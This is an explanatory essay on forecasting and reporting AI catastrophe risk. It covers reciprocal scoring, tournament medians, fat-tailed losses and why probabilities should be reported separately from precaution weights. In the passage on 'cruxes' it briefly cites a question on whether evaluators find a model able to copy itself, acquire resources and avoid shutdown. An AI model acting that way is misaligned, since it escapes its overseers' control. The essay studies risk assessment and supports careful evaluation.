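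A grader also can't make up for the shortage of cases by collecting past disasters and checking who predicted them, because that rewards forecasters who always predict disaster. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) reports simulations in which proper scores with extra weight on extreme outcomes ranked a forecaster whose probabilities were exactly right above one who exaggerated the chance of extremes, but these scores also require the cases in which no disaster occurred.

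### Predicting other forecasters

Reciprocal scoring replaces the missing outcome with other people's forecasts. The organiser divides forecasters with strong records into separate teams and rewards each person for predicting the other team's median. FRI used a version of this for the tournament's long-run questions, including the one that produced the 0.38% forecast.

Karger and colleagues explain the incentive with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can answer 0 with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. They win a prize only if all three agree. Any of the three answers can be stable, since nobody gains by being the only one to change. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious work, and all three expect such work to lead to the same answer,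 their best response is to do it too. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Mantic Monday 11/15* similarly argues that if all the teams expect the others to strive for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to agree on.

Karger and colleagues tested the method in 2021 on ten questions that resolved within a month, on topics such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. The first could win prizes for forecasts close to the outcome, the second for forecasts close to those of a panel of superforecasters, and the third only by lottery. On a standardised measure of error, where lower is better, the group medians were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34. The first two did not differ significantly. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of forecasts, people rewarded for matching the panel did slightly worse than those rewarded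 for matching the outcome.

This is good evidence that the method can motivate people, but weaker evidence that it works for questions about extinction. The superforecasters on the panel could win prizes for matching what happened, so anyone predicting their forecasts had a reason to think about the facts. On a question about 2100, the panel members are also predicting other people's forecasts, and no outcome will correct any of them.

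In a second study, two teams of a dozen experienced forecasters predicted how 13 policies would affect COVID-19 deaths in the United States. The teams did not communicate, yet their policy rankings had a correlation of 0.83. Some later research on similar policies supported the ranking but found weaker evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had considered the most effective single measure. In early August 2020, their median forecast of total deaths for that year was 280,000. The official count was just under 379,000, which shows that two independent teams can agree closely and still both underestimate the danger.

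The main objection is that the method rewards agreement. If a forecaster believes that the risk is 5% but expects the other team's median to be 0.4%, she scores best by reporting 0.4%. Karger and colleagues admit this and suggest remedies, including choosing forecasters with strong records, who have less reason to think that the others are biased, and making the teams large enough that useful information rarely stays private. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. In a survey after the COVID-19 study, 12 of 19 forecasters said that they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said that they had sometimes reported something else, which differed from their beliefs by 15% on average.

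Forecasters with good records on ordinary questions may still share a bias about catastrophes. If a forecaster thinks the other team doubles its estimates because extinction would be so terrible, reciprocal scoring rewards her for doubling hers. The method can therefore preserve a severity effect that an ordinary proper score would penalise.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that forecasters need a way to improve their accuracy through more work, and doubt that they have one for AI extinction. They also expect the tournament's published medians to influence any later round. A forecaster trying to predict the others' answers can now start from 0.38% without doing any research.

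### What near-term questions can validate

Some of the tournament's questions have short deadlines. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* counts 38 resolved questions out of 172, on subjects including bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and AI benchmarks. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on them. This result gives no reason to prefer either group's forecast of AI extinction, for which the median was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among experts. Even if one group had been clearly more accurate, that would have been only indirect evidence, since skill at forecasting benchmark results may not carry over to forecasting a loss of control.

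Near-term questions can also cover events that might be steps towards catastrophe. Rosenberg and colleagues asked both sides to look for "cruxes", questions resolving by 2030 that would do most to change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

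An illustration in their report shows why so much disagreement would remain. A sceptic gives a crux a 20% chance of happening. She puts the risk of catastrophe at 3.37% if it does and 0.41% if it doesn't, so her overall estimate is

0.20 × 3.37% + 0.80 × 0.41% ≈ 1%.

In 2030, a grader can score the 20% forecast. The answer will also show which of the sceptic's two conditional probabilities applies, but not whether either is right. If the 3.37% should have been 30%, she could forecast every crux perfectly and still underestimate the probability of catastrophe.

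Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasting AI milestones because forecasters can build a relevant track record on them. But they warn that the milestones easiest to check may not be very informative for policymakers. On the forecasting site Metaculus, more than 1,300 people collectively gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number, but only because the question defined intelligence by performance on graduate exams.

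Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that better forecasts would be worth having even if the gains were modest and limited to the next one to five years, because so many lives are at stake. That is a reason to pay for near-term forecasts, but not to treat them as a test of probabilities for 2100.

### Probabilities and the size of the loss

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about extreme risks, objects to the yes/no question itself. In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (2019), he describes a trader who predicts that the market will rise but bets on a fall. The trader thinks a rise is more likely, but that a fall could be very large.

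The mathematical version compares two quantities. One is the expected loss from all events above some size K. The other is K multiplied by the probability of exceeding K, which is what remains if one treats every such event as having size K. For thin-tailed quantities, such as those with a normal distribution, the ratio of the first to the second approaches 1 as K grows. For fat-tailed quantities, where the probability of exceeding K falls in proportion to K^(−α), it approaches

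α / (α − 1).

The ratio is 2 if α is 2, and about 7.7 if α is 1.15.

Suppose the assessor defines a serious incident as one that causes at least $10 million of damage, and still puts its probability at 2%. If few incidents go far beyond $10 million, the expected loss is about $0.2 million. With α = 2 it is $0.4 million, and with α = 1.15 it is about $1.5 million. A precaution that costs $0.5 million is worth taking only in the last case, yet her forecast and her expected score are the same in all three. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020) summarizes this idea as "payoff swamps probability".

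Taleb also thinks psychologists have been too quick to say that people overestimate rare dangers. People who give a high number for deaths from floods or botulism may have included severity in their answer. If so, they gave a loss-adjusted report without being asked, and a psychologist who compares it with a frequency will misread it.

In 2022, Taleb and colleagues called the superforecasting programme a "masquerade" that claimed to use contests to assess tail risks. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, reply that assessing tail risks was never the programme's purpose. The US intelligence agencies that sponsored it wanted better answers to questions that would resolve soon, and the organisers chose events that seemed to have a 10% to 90% chance of happening.

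Tetlock and colleagues regard the two programmes as complementary. Better forecasters let a decision maker catch more real threats for the same number of false alarms. In their illustration, a government that wants to catch half of all real threats would get false alarms in 16% of harmless cases with superforecasters and in 31% with ordinary forecasters. Taleb's warnings then apply to deciding how many false alarms to accept when missing a threat could be ruinous.

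They also argue that nobody can avoid judging probabilities. Taleb and colleagues accept that some claims of risk are frivolous, but rejecting those claims requires judging them improbable enough to dismiss. Without that judgment, anyone with a frightening enough story could veto a technology, and people have told such stories about the Large Hadron Collider.

That argument shows convincingly that people need tail probabilities, but not that superforecasters can estimate them well. Tetlock and colleagues expect the benefit of their methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer, and say that nobody has tested the methods on tail risks. A record on questions with probabilities between 10% and 90% is therefore weak support for an estimate of 0.38%.

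Taleb's objection applies more to "a serious incident" than to extinction, because the number of deaths in an extinction does not vary much. For incidents, forecasters can give a distribution of the damage as well as the probability that an incident occurs. Tetlock and colleagues agree that assessing tail risks calls for such distributions, and for proper scores fitted to the decision maker's losses. But estimating a distribution takes even more data than estimating a single probability, because the far tail depends on events larger than any so far.

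### Whether governments should use the estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists, object to governments basing policy on forecasts of rare AI catastrophes, though not to people making them. A forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, as car insurers do, or with a reliable theory. For asteroid impacts, astronomers can combine the two by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts to large ones. For human extinction caused by AI, Narayanan and Kapoor find neither comparable cases nor an adequate theory, so they think a forecast rests on the forecaster's judgement, which they see no way to check.

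Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, similarly notes that AI alignment lacks the failure statistics, well-defined faults and stable conditions that aircraft engineers have when they aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Lohn also thinks a single probability is a poor description of so much ignorance, and suggests that experts state separately how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe.

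Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to study it and because the log score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% and is wrong. A proper score rewards an unsure forecaster for reporting the mean of her probability estimates, as their own footnote acknowledges, so their inference that she should report the higher end of her range isn't quite right. If she thinks that 0.01%, 0.1% and 10% are equally plausible values for the risk, the mean is about 3.4%. That is far above the middle value, but it isn't adjusted for how harmful the catastrophe would be.

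Narayanan and Kapoor argue on political grounds that a state needs reasons its citizens can examine before it restricts their freedom, for example by banning the open release of AI models. They therefore put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, and prefer policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. One reader commented on their essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident in their own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase it. The reader added that governments should also want policies that work if the risk is high.

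Navaie, by contrast, wants researchers to treat every claim that a system is safe as false until it has survived severe tests, because some failures would be irreversible. He agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that the probability estimates are weak. They disagree about which mistake to guard against (a needless restriction or a missed catastrophe), and more accurate forecasts would not settle that.

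How much the unreliability matters depends on what the precaution costs. One sceptic in the 2023 study wrote that governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance that 60% of humanity dies as to a 25% chance. This is plausible for a cheap precaution. A precaution that costs 0.05% of the loss it would avert is worth taking at both the sceptics' 0.12% and the concerned group's 20%, so a government need not decide who is right. If halting AI development would cost 1% of that loss, it is worth doing at 20% but not at 0.12%. A government that wants to justify a halt by its expected benefit then has to choose between the two estimates, and no available score can show which is more accurate.

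## Ways to report an AI risk without mixing estimate and precaution

Readers especially need to know what a reported probability means when no score can settle whose estimate is better. If an assessor believes the probability of an incident is 2% but reports 17% because she counts a missed incident ten times as heavily as a false alarm, her number already includes a precaution. A reader who mistakes 17% for her belief will then add a second one.

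### Reading an adjusted number as a plain one

Reader One, whose threshold is 1%, would take the precaution at either 2% or 17%, so the exaggeration does not harm Reader One. Reader Two, whose threshold is 5%, now spends 1 to avert an expected loss of 0.4. The adjustment changes decisions only for readers whose thresholds lie between 2% and 17%, and it makes all of them worse off. Those near the top of the range lose the most. For example, a reader with 100 at stake and a threshold of 15% ends up paying 15 to avert an expected loss of 2.

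Two's threshold already allows for the harm of a missed incident, so the same harm counts twice. It can count more often if the report passes through several people. A safety manager who takes the 17% as an unweighted estimate and applies the same 10 to 1 weighting will report 67%, and a regulator who repeats this will report 95%. Each of the three has allowed for the harm only once, and none has new evidence.

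### How cautious inputs multiply

The exaggeration is harder to notice when an assessor applies it to the parts of an estimate. Suppose an incident requires four steps, each with a 30% chance of success once the previous one has succeeded. The probability of all four is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. An assessor who raises each probability to 50% to be safe gets 0.5⁴, or about 6.3%.

Moving from 30% to 50% corresponds to weights of only 2.3 to 1. Applying those weights once, to the final figure, would have raised it from 0.8% to 1.9%. Applying them at every step raises the estimate above both readers' thresholds. Reader One then gives up 1 to avert an expected loss of 0.8, and Reader Two gives up 1 to avert an expected loss of 0.16.

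Nichols and Zeckhauser give a similar warning about cancer regulation. If an agency doubles each of five independent factors and then multiplies them, its estimate will be 32 times the expected risk. They also describe an analysis of perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, in which experts considered just two plausible values for each of three factors. The highest estimate was 35,000 times the lowest, and an agency following standard procedure would have used the highest.

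Compounding can also undermine an agency's own policy on how cautious to be. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decided that after the clean-up of a toxic waste site, no more than 5–10% of the people exposed should face a risk above its goal. According to *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments*, the agency's guidance on methods and exposure then distorted that target. For example, suppose that a person's risk is the product of three independent factors that all follow lognormal distributions with the same spread. If an analyst sets each factor at the level that 5% of people exceed, only about 0.2% of people will have a risk above the resulting estimate.

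Errors in a chain of steps can also make a risk look too small. In their methodology for AI risk models, Murray and colleagues avoid steps that could fail for the same reason as an earlier step, because including them would count one obstacle twice. If two of the four 30% steps above describe the same firewall, the correct probability is 0.3³, or 2.7%, instead of 0.8%. An analyst who suspects such a mistake should remove the duplicate step. If she raises the probabilities of the other steps instead, the two errors may not cancel out.

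### Pooling, updating and checking

Adjusted numbers cause further errors when people combine them. Suppose two assessors both start from a base rate of 1%, and each finds independent evidence that doubles the odds of an incident, so each believes the probability is 2%. Correctly combining their evidence means doubling the odds twice, which gives about 4%. If both adjust their reports to 17%, a reader who takes the reports as unadjusted estimates will infer that each assessor found evidence strong enough to multiply the odds by 20. Combining the two reports the same way then gives 80%.

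New evidence doesn't remove the exaggeration either. Suppose the model passes a test, and a pass is five times as likely for a model that will not contribute to an incident as for one that will. A belief of 2% should fall to 0.4%, at which point the reader can stop paying for the precaution. A reader who started from 17% gets 3.9% instead, and so keeps paying 1 to avert an expected loss of 0.4. The adjustment did the reader no harm when the assessor made it, but it costs the reader money after good news.

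Readers cannot tell from the assessor's record how much she exaggerates if her weights vary, as they will if she gives worse events larger weights. Suppose she uses 2 to 1 for minor outages and 10 to 1 for serious incidents. Outages are common, so her readers soon find that when she says 18%, an outage follows about 10% of the time, and they learn to halve her odds. If they also halve the odds behind her 17% for a serious incident, they get 9%, which is still far above her belief of 2% and above Two's threshold.

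### A probability with a separate threshold

The assessor could instead write: "The probability of a serious incident within a year is 2%. If an incident would cost you 100 and the precaution costs 1, the precaution is worth taking when the probability is above 1%." Readers can then see her probability estimate, and a reader who would lose only 20 can replace the 100 with that figure. A grader can score the 2% with any strictly proper rule.

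This format can also account for strong feelings about a particular harm. Some people want regulators to assess cancer risks more cautiously because they think cancer is an especially bad way to die. Nichols and Zeckhauser reply that a government which shares this view should give more weight to preventing cancer deaths, without overstating how likely they are. They compare this to a school choosing between two reading programmes. If the school cares most about its weakest readers, it should give their progress more weight, but it has no reason to exaggerate how well a programme works for them. Similarly, if One decides that an incident would be twice as bad as its financial cost, One's threshold falls from 1% to 0.5% and the probability stays at 2%.

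A company that wants to release a model can still manipulate the report by choosing the threshold after seeing the estimate. It can avoid suspicion of doing so by publishing the threshold first. An assessor who knows the threshold can also move her probability to the side she prefers, as she can in every other format.

### A distribution or an upper bound

A single probability does not show how firm the evidence is. For example, the assessor might think there is a 70% chance that the model belongs to a type with a yearly risk of 0.5%, and a 30% chance that it belongs to a type with a yearly risk of 5.5%. The mean is 2%, so both readers should act as they would if given only the 2% figure. But the distribution also shows that further tests could be worth up to 0.35 to One and 0.03 to Two. If the assessor already knew that the risk was exactly 2%, the tests would be worth nothing to either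 reader.

If a forecaster publishes only a 95% upper bound of 5.5%, readers cannot recover her mean estimate. She would report the same bound if she saw a 94% chance that the risk is zero and a 6% chance that it is 5.5%. Her mean would then be 0.33%, which is too low to justify the precaution.

Nichols and Zeckhauser use two chemicals to show that even a person who hates risk can go wrong by comparing worst cases. Chemical A gives 1 in 10,000 people cancer for each year of exposure. Chemical B is probably harmless, but there is a 5% chance that it gives 1 in 1,000 people cancer. B's worst case is worse, but its expected risk is 1 in 20,000, half that of A. Someone who chooses A to be safe doubles their chance of cancer. Disliking risk does not change which chemical is better, because both have the same two possible outcomes, cancer or no cancer.

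If scientists tell a minister only that the risk lies between 0.5% and 5.5%, she has to judge which end is more likely. Nichols and Zeckhauser object that a policymaker is then answering a scientific question, just as scientists make a policy decision when they hide a safety margin in an estimate. They want assessors to say how likely each estimate is to be correct.

A grader can use one year's outcome to score only the mean of the assessor's distribution. If that mean is 2%, she receives the same score as if she had been certain of 2%. Testing the spread requires several models that share an unknown risk. The upper end is therefore easy to manipulate, since she could raise it and lower the rest to keep the mean at 2% without changing her score on any single outcome.

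She could describe the evidence in words instead. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, report some consensus among risk researchers that a probability is most useful when accompanied by a judgement of how strong the supporting knowledge is. Calling the knowledge weak doesn't criticise the assessor, who may have done careful work with little data. In their review of studies of bias in hiring tools, only one of about twenty common metrics could express uncertainty as a probability, and three-quarters of the results had no estimate of variability. They propose a standard report card for AI risks, but nobody has yet tested whether it helps readers.

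### An adjusted number with its weights

An assessor who insists on reporting 17% can publish the 10-to-1 loss weights beside it. Any reader can then divide the odds by ten to recover the 2% estimate, which a grader can score. Readers whose losses differ from the assessor's have to do this arithmetic before they can use the number.

Rounding can make it impossible to recover the assessor's belief from the report. At weights of 100 to 1, every belief between 40% and 67% turns into a report that rounds to 99%. Readers also need to see the weights alongside the number, but a news headline will probably give only "17%", and someone who later copies the number into a database may not copy the note explaining it. An assessor who wants to alarm people can disclose the weights and count on others to leave them out. She could also state weights she never used, and nobody could prove it because nobody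 else knows her belief.

### Belief and plausibility

Lohn, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, uses a die to explain his alternative to a single probability. You have seen three of its six sides, one with a star and two blank. What can you say about the chance of rolling a star?

- The belief is 1/6, because you have evidence of one star.
- The plausibility is 4/6, because you can rule out only the two blank sides.
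- A reasonable probability is 1/3, if you assume that the hidden sides resemble the ones you have seen.

The gap between belief and plausibility measures ignorance. Someone who had seen all six sides would give the same number for all three.

Lohn suggests that experts divide their judgement of an AI catastrophe into three parts that add up to 1: certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N) and ignorance (I). Then

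belief = C,
plausibility = C + I,
probability = C / (C + N).

The probability does not depend on I. The assessor's 2% could therefore come from C = 0.02, N = 0.98 and no ignorance, or from C = 0.0002, N = 0.0098 and I = 0.99. In the second case the belief is 0.02% and the plausibility is 99%. Both readers' thresholds lie between these numbers, so neither can decide from the pair alone. They can get 2% from Lohn's formula, but only by assuming that the unknown 99% would divide in the same proportion as the known 1%. If they split the ignorance evenly, they get about 50%.

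The same difficulty arises when an analyst combines experts. In Lohn's illustration, two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If they are ignorant about the rest, their combined belief is 32% and the plausibility is 100%, because neither has any evidence against a catastrophe. If they are instead certain that the rest counts against a catastrophe, they agree on a catastrophe with weight 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03, agree on none with weight 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, and contradict each other with the remaining 0.29. Dempster's rule, a common method, discards the contradiction and rescales the rest, which gives a belief and a plausibility of 4%. Yager's rule treats the contradiction as ignorance, which gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%. An analyst can therefore get a large or a small number by choosing among defensible methods.

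It is also unclear how a grader could score the pair, because a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 100% are compatible with every outcome. Lohn concedes that the combination rules can produce strange results and that beliefs and plausibilities may be less accurate than probabilities, since analysts have had less practice with them. His main aim is better communication, but a plausibility of 99% could easily frighten a reader who mistakes it for a probability.

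The three-part judgement is more useful for finding out why experts disagree. Lohn shows that the sceptics and the concerned experts in the 2023 study of AI risk could in principle have had the same belief in catastrophe, 0.05%. The sceptics would get a probability of 0.1% if they had strong evidence against a catastrophe (N = 0.4995), while the concerned experts would get 25% if they had almost none (N = 0.0015). He doubts this happened, because the two groups gave different positive reasons, but the study did not include the questions that would settle it. Lohn would still ask experts for a probability, so their answers about the evidence can supplement a plain 2%.

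### An expected loss with its parts

An expected loss combines probability and harm explicitly. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026), a proposal for monitoring AI systems after deployment, defines AI risk this way, multiplying the harm from each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. One's expected loss of 2 is greater than the cost of the precaution, so One can quickly decide to take it.

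If a report gives only an expected loss of 2, readers can't tell whether it means a 2% chance of losing 100 or a 0.02% chance of losing 10,000. The difference matters to a company that would go bankrupt after losing 100, because in the second case its own expected loss is only 0.02 and other people would bear most of the harm. If the report gives the probability and the loss separately, readers can substitute their own loss and a grader can score the probability.

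Reporting the probability separately from the number of deaths also lets readers give extra weight to large disasters. Nichols and Zeckhauser mention a proposal that the perceived loss from an accident rises with the square of the number of deaths, so that one accident that kills 1,000 people is as bad as a million accidents that kill one person each. They are very sceptical of the proposal, but add that even if it were right, it would not justify inflating the probability. Readers who accept it can square the number of deaths in the report themselves.

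The severity figure is the easiest part to manipulate, because an incident may not happen for decades, and until it does nobody can check an inflated damage estimate against the outcome. Murray and colleagues suggest statements of the form "there is an X% probability of more than $Y of damage in a year", which a grader can check annually. They also point out that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly figures don't change, analysts know to review the model.

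| Format | Can readers recover the 2%? | Can readers with other losses use it? | Can a grader score it? | Easiest manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability and separate threshold | Yes | Yes | Yes | Choosing the threshold after seeing the estimate |
| Distribution with its mean | Yes | Yes | The mean, but the spread only over many cases | Stretching the upper end |
| Upper bound alone | No | No | Only over many cases | Choosing a higher quantile |
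| Adjusted number with weights | Yes, by calculation | Yes, after the calculation | Yes, after the calculation | Relying on others to drop the weights |
| Belief and plausibility | Only with an assumption about the unknown part | Not directly | Hardly | Choosing how to treat ignorance |
| Expected loss with its parts | Yes | Yes | The probability, but the severity only after incidents | Inflating the severity |

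For most purposes, the assessor should start with the plain probability and a threshold. She should add the distribution if further testing is possible, and the likely size of the damage if it could vary widely. She can do all of this without changing the 2%.

### The case for adjusting the number

Some experts nevertheless think that caution belongs inside an assessment. An appendix to a National Academies report describes committee members who wanted the EPA's default assumptions to be scientifically plausible and, equally important, "conservative", meaning that they tend to protect public health when the science is uncertain. Their view is most persuasive when scientists have no good way to weigh the alternatives and someone has to choose one.

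But when the agency later becomes less cautious, the change in its estimate will look like a scientific discovery. Resources' *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative?* reports that after criticism of its conservative assumptions, the EPA began to reconsider its estimates for several substances, including arsenic and dioxin. Every proposed revision lowered the estimate, generally by a factor of about ten. Someone who saw only the new figure could not know how much of the change came from better evidence and how much from less caution.

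An assessor might also have only one reader, One, whose losses she knows. Reporting 17% instead of her estimate of 2% leads One to the same decision as recommending the precaution, but the recommendation would be true. The exaggerated report can also mislead One if One's losses change. If One buys insurance that covers nine-tenths of the damage, One's threshold rises to 10%, and the old report of 17% will lead One to pay 1 to avert an expected loss of 0.2.

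Sometimes there is no time to explain thresholds, such as when a flood is approaching. It then makes sense to tell people to leave instead of expecting them to do a cost-loss calculation. But the lack of time doesn't justify reporting a 2% risk as 17%, because people would still have to work out what to do.

The strongest reason to adjust a probability estimate is that readers may underreact to small probabilities, even when the possible loss is large. Experiments are needed to test whether they do, and whether adding a recommendation to an unadjusted 2% estimate would help.

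### How people respond to probabilities and recommendations

Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, tested this with a version of the cost-loss model. In each of 100 rounds, students chose between paying a fixed cost and risking a loss of 100 tokens. The cost was 25 tokens for half the students and 75 for the rest, so their thresholds were 25% and 75%. All knew that the probability of a loss would average 50% over the rounds. Some learned nothing more, while others saw the exact probability for the round, a recommendation based on it, or both. Each group had 30 students, who earned about $17 on average. The table shows how often they made the choice with the lower expected cost.

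| What students saw | Cost 25: paid when paying was better | Cost 25: took the risk when that was better | Cost 75: paid when paying was better | Cost 75: took the risk when that was better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the average | 70% | 28% | 22% | 77% |
| Probability | 78% | 94% | 88% | 81% |
| Recommendation | 87% | 68% | 62% | 86% |
| Both | 83% | 91% | 82% | 83% |

Recommendations worked slightly better than probabilities when they matched what students would probably have done anyway, but probabilities worked much better when the forecast favored a different choice. For example, at a cost of 75, most students took the risk by default. When paying was the better option, students chose correctly 88% of the time with a probability but only 62% with a recommendation. Giving students both captured most of the benefit of each.

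The results give some support to the worry about underreaction. When the precaution was cheap, students who saw only the probability failed to pay in 22% of the rounds in which they should have. Adding a recommendation reduced this to 17%, and replacing the probability with a recommendation reduced it to 13%. When the precaution was expensive, students who saw the probability more often made the opposite mistake, paying in 19% of the rounds in which they should have taken the risk. An assessor who exaggerated the risk to everyone would have helped the first group and harmed the second.

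False alarms weakened the recommendations more. Bolton and Katok estimated how earlier wrong forecasts, in either direction, affected later choices. They estimated that ten more wrong forecasts reduced the odds of a student following advice to depart from the usual choice by about 40% if the student could see probabilities, and by about 60% if not. A recommendation doesn't include the chance that it is wrong, so students may have taken each error as a sign that the adviser was unreliable.

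In a second study at another university, Bolton and Katok explained to some students how the recommendation followed from the cost, the loss and the probability. Among students who saw only recommendations, the explanation did not significantly change how often they followed them. Students who also saw the probability did much better when the forecast called for a change, with or without the explanation. A developer that publishes its decision rule but keeps its probabilities secret should therefore not expect people to trust the rule as much as they would if they also saw the probabilities.

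None of these students faced the assessor's problem, which combines a rare event, a low threshold and a habit of not taking the precaution. They also received feedback after every round, while a company deciding about an AI incident may get at most one useful outcome in ten years.

### False alarms and ranges

*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports similar results from a weather experiment. Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice from a decision aid. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports that 354 people took part. False alarms made them moderately less willing to take precautions. Warnings worked best when they included a probability, according to the article's headline.

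Readers of a plain report will still have some false alarms. If Reader One takes the precaution whenever the risk is 2%, it will prove unnecessary 49 times in 50. Reader Two would not take the precaution at 2%, and so would have no false alarms. But if the assessor reports the same risk as 17%, Reader Two will take it, and it will prove unnecessary just as often. Reader One knew to expect this rate, while Reader Two acted because the assessor had exaggerated the risk.

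Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, extended the cost-loss model to include people ignoring warnings after false alarms. They estimate that running up the hill costs the villagers $60 and losing three sheep costs them $600, so the boy should cry "wolf" whenever the probability is above 10%. Up to 90% of his cries may then be false alarms, and the villagers in the fable stop listening well before that. In the simplest version of the model, every forecast probability is equally common, and the share of people who obey a warning equals the threshold, the probability above which the forecaster warns. If the precaution costs almost nothing, the best threshold is then 1/√3, or about 58%, whereas it would be near zero if people always obeyed.

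This is an argument for warning less often, which is the opposite of exaggerating. Roulston and Smith assumed the relation between false alarms and obedience and did not measure it, so their result is not strong evidence about real people. Moving the warning threshold also reduced costs by less than 5% for rare events and readers very intolerant of false alarms. More generally, they argue that the problem applies to warnings, and that forecasters who give only probabilities "need not, and should not" move them away from their best estimate.

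There is less evidence on ranges. In *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2011) suggested that a range might increase trust because the actual weather will often fall inside it, but they offered this as a reason to do the research. Bolton and Katok cite a 2012 finding by David Budescu and colleagues that people interpret verbal terms such as "unlikely" more consistently when a probability range appears beside them. This supports adding numbers to the words in a system card, but it does not show that people make better decisions with a range than with its mean.

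### Whether readers correct for exaggeration

Readers who know the exact weights behind a cautious number can correct for them, but there is little sign that people do so when they have to guess the weights. This weakens one defence an assessor might give for reporting 17%, which is that everyone knows such numbers are cautious. The weather staff in the risk-matrix study didn't correct for exaggerated warnings, but nobody had told them the warnings were exaggerated, so the study didn't test how readers treat an exaggeration they know about.

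Nichols and Zeckhauser expect some officials to discount estimates once they realise that assessors routinely inflate them. They see this as a further problem, because officials who distrust the numbers may instead base decisions on what an industry can afford or on political pressure. Officials will also discount by different amounts, so two agencies could read the same report and act on different estimates of the risk.

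Even a perfect correction works only while the assessor keeps exaggerating. Suppose One learns over the years to divide this assessor's odds by ten, and so correctly reads her 17% as 2%. When she retires, her successor reports an unexaggerated 2%. One also divides those odds by ten, gets 0.2%, and drops a precaution worth twice its cost. The successor will have to exaggerate too unless she can convince One that the practice has changed.
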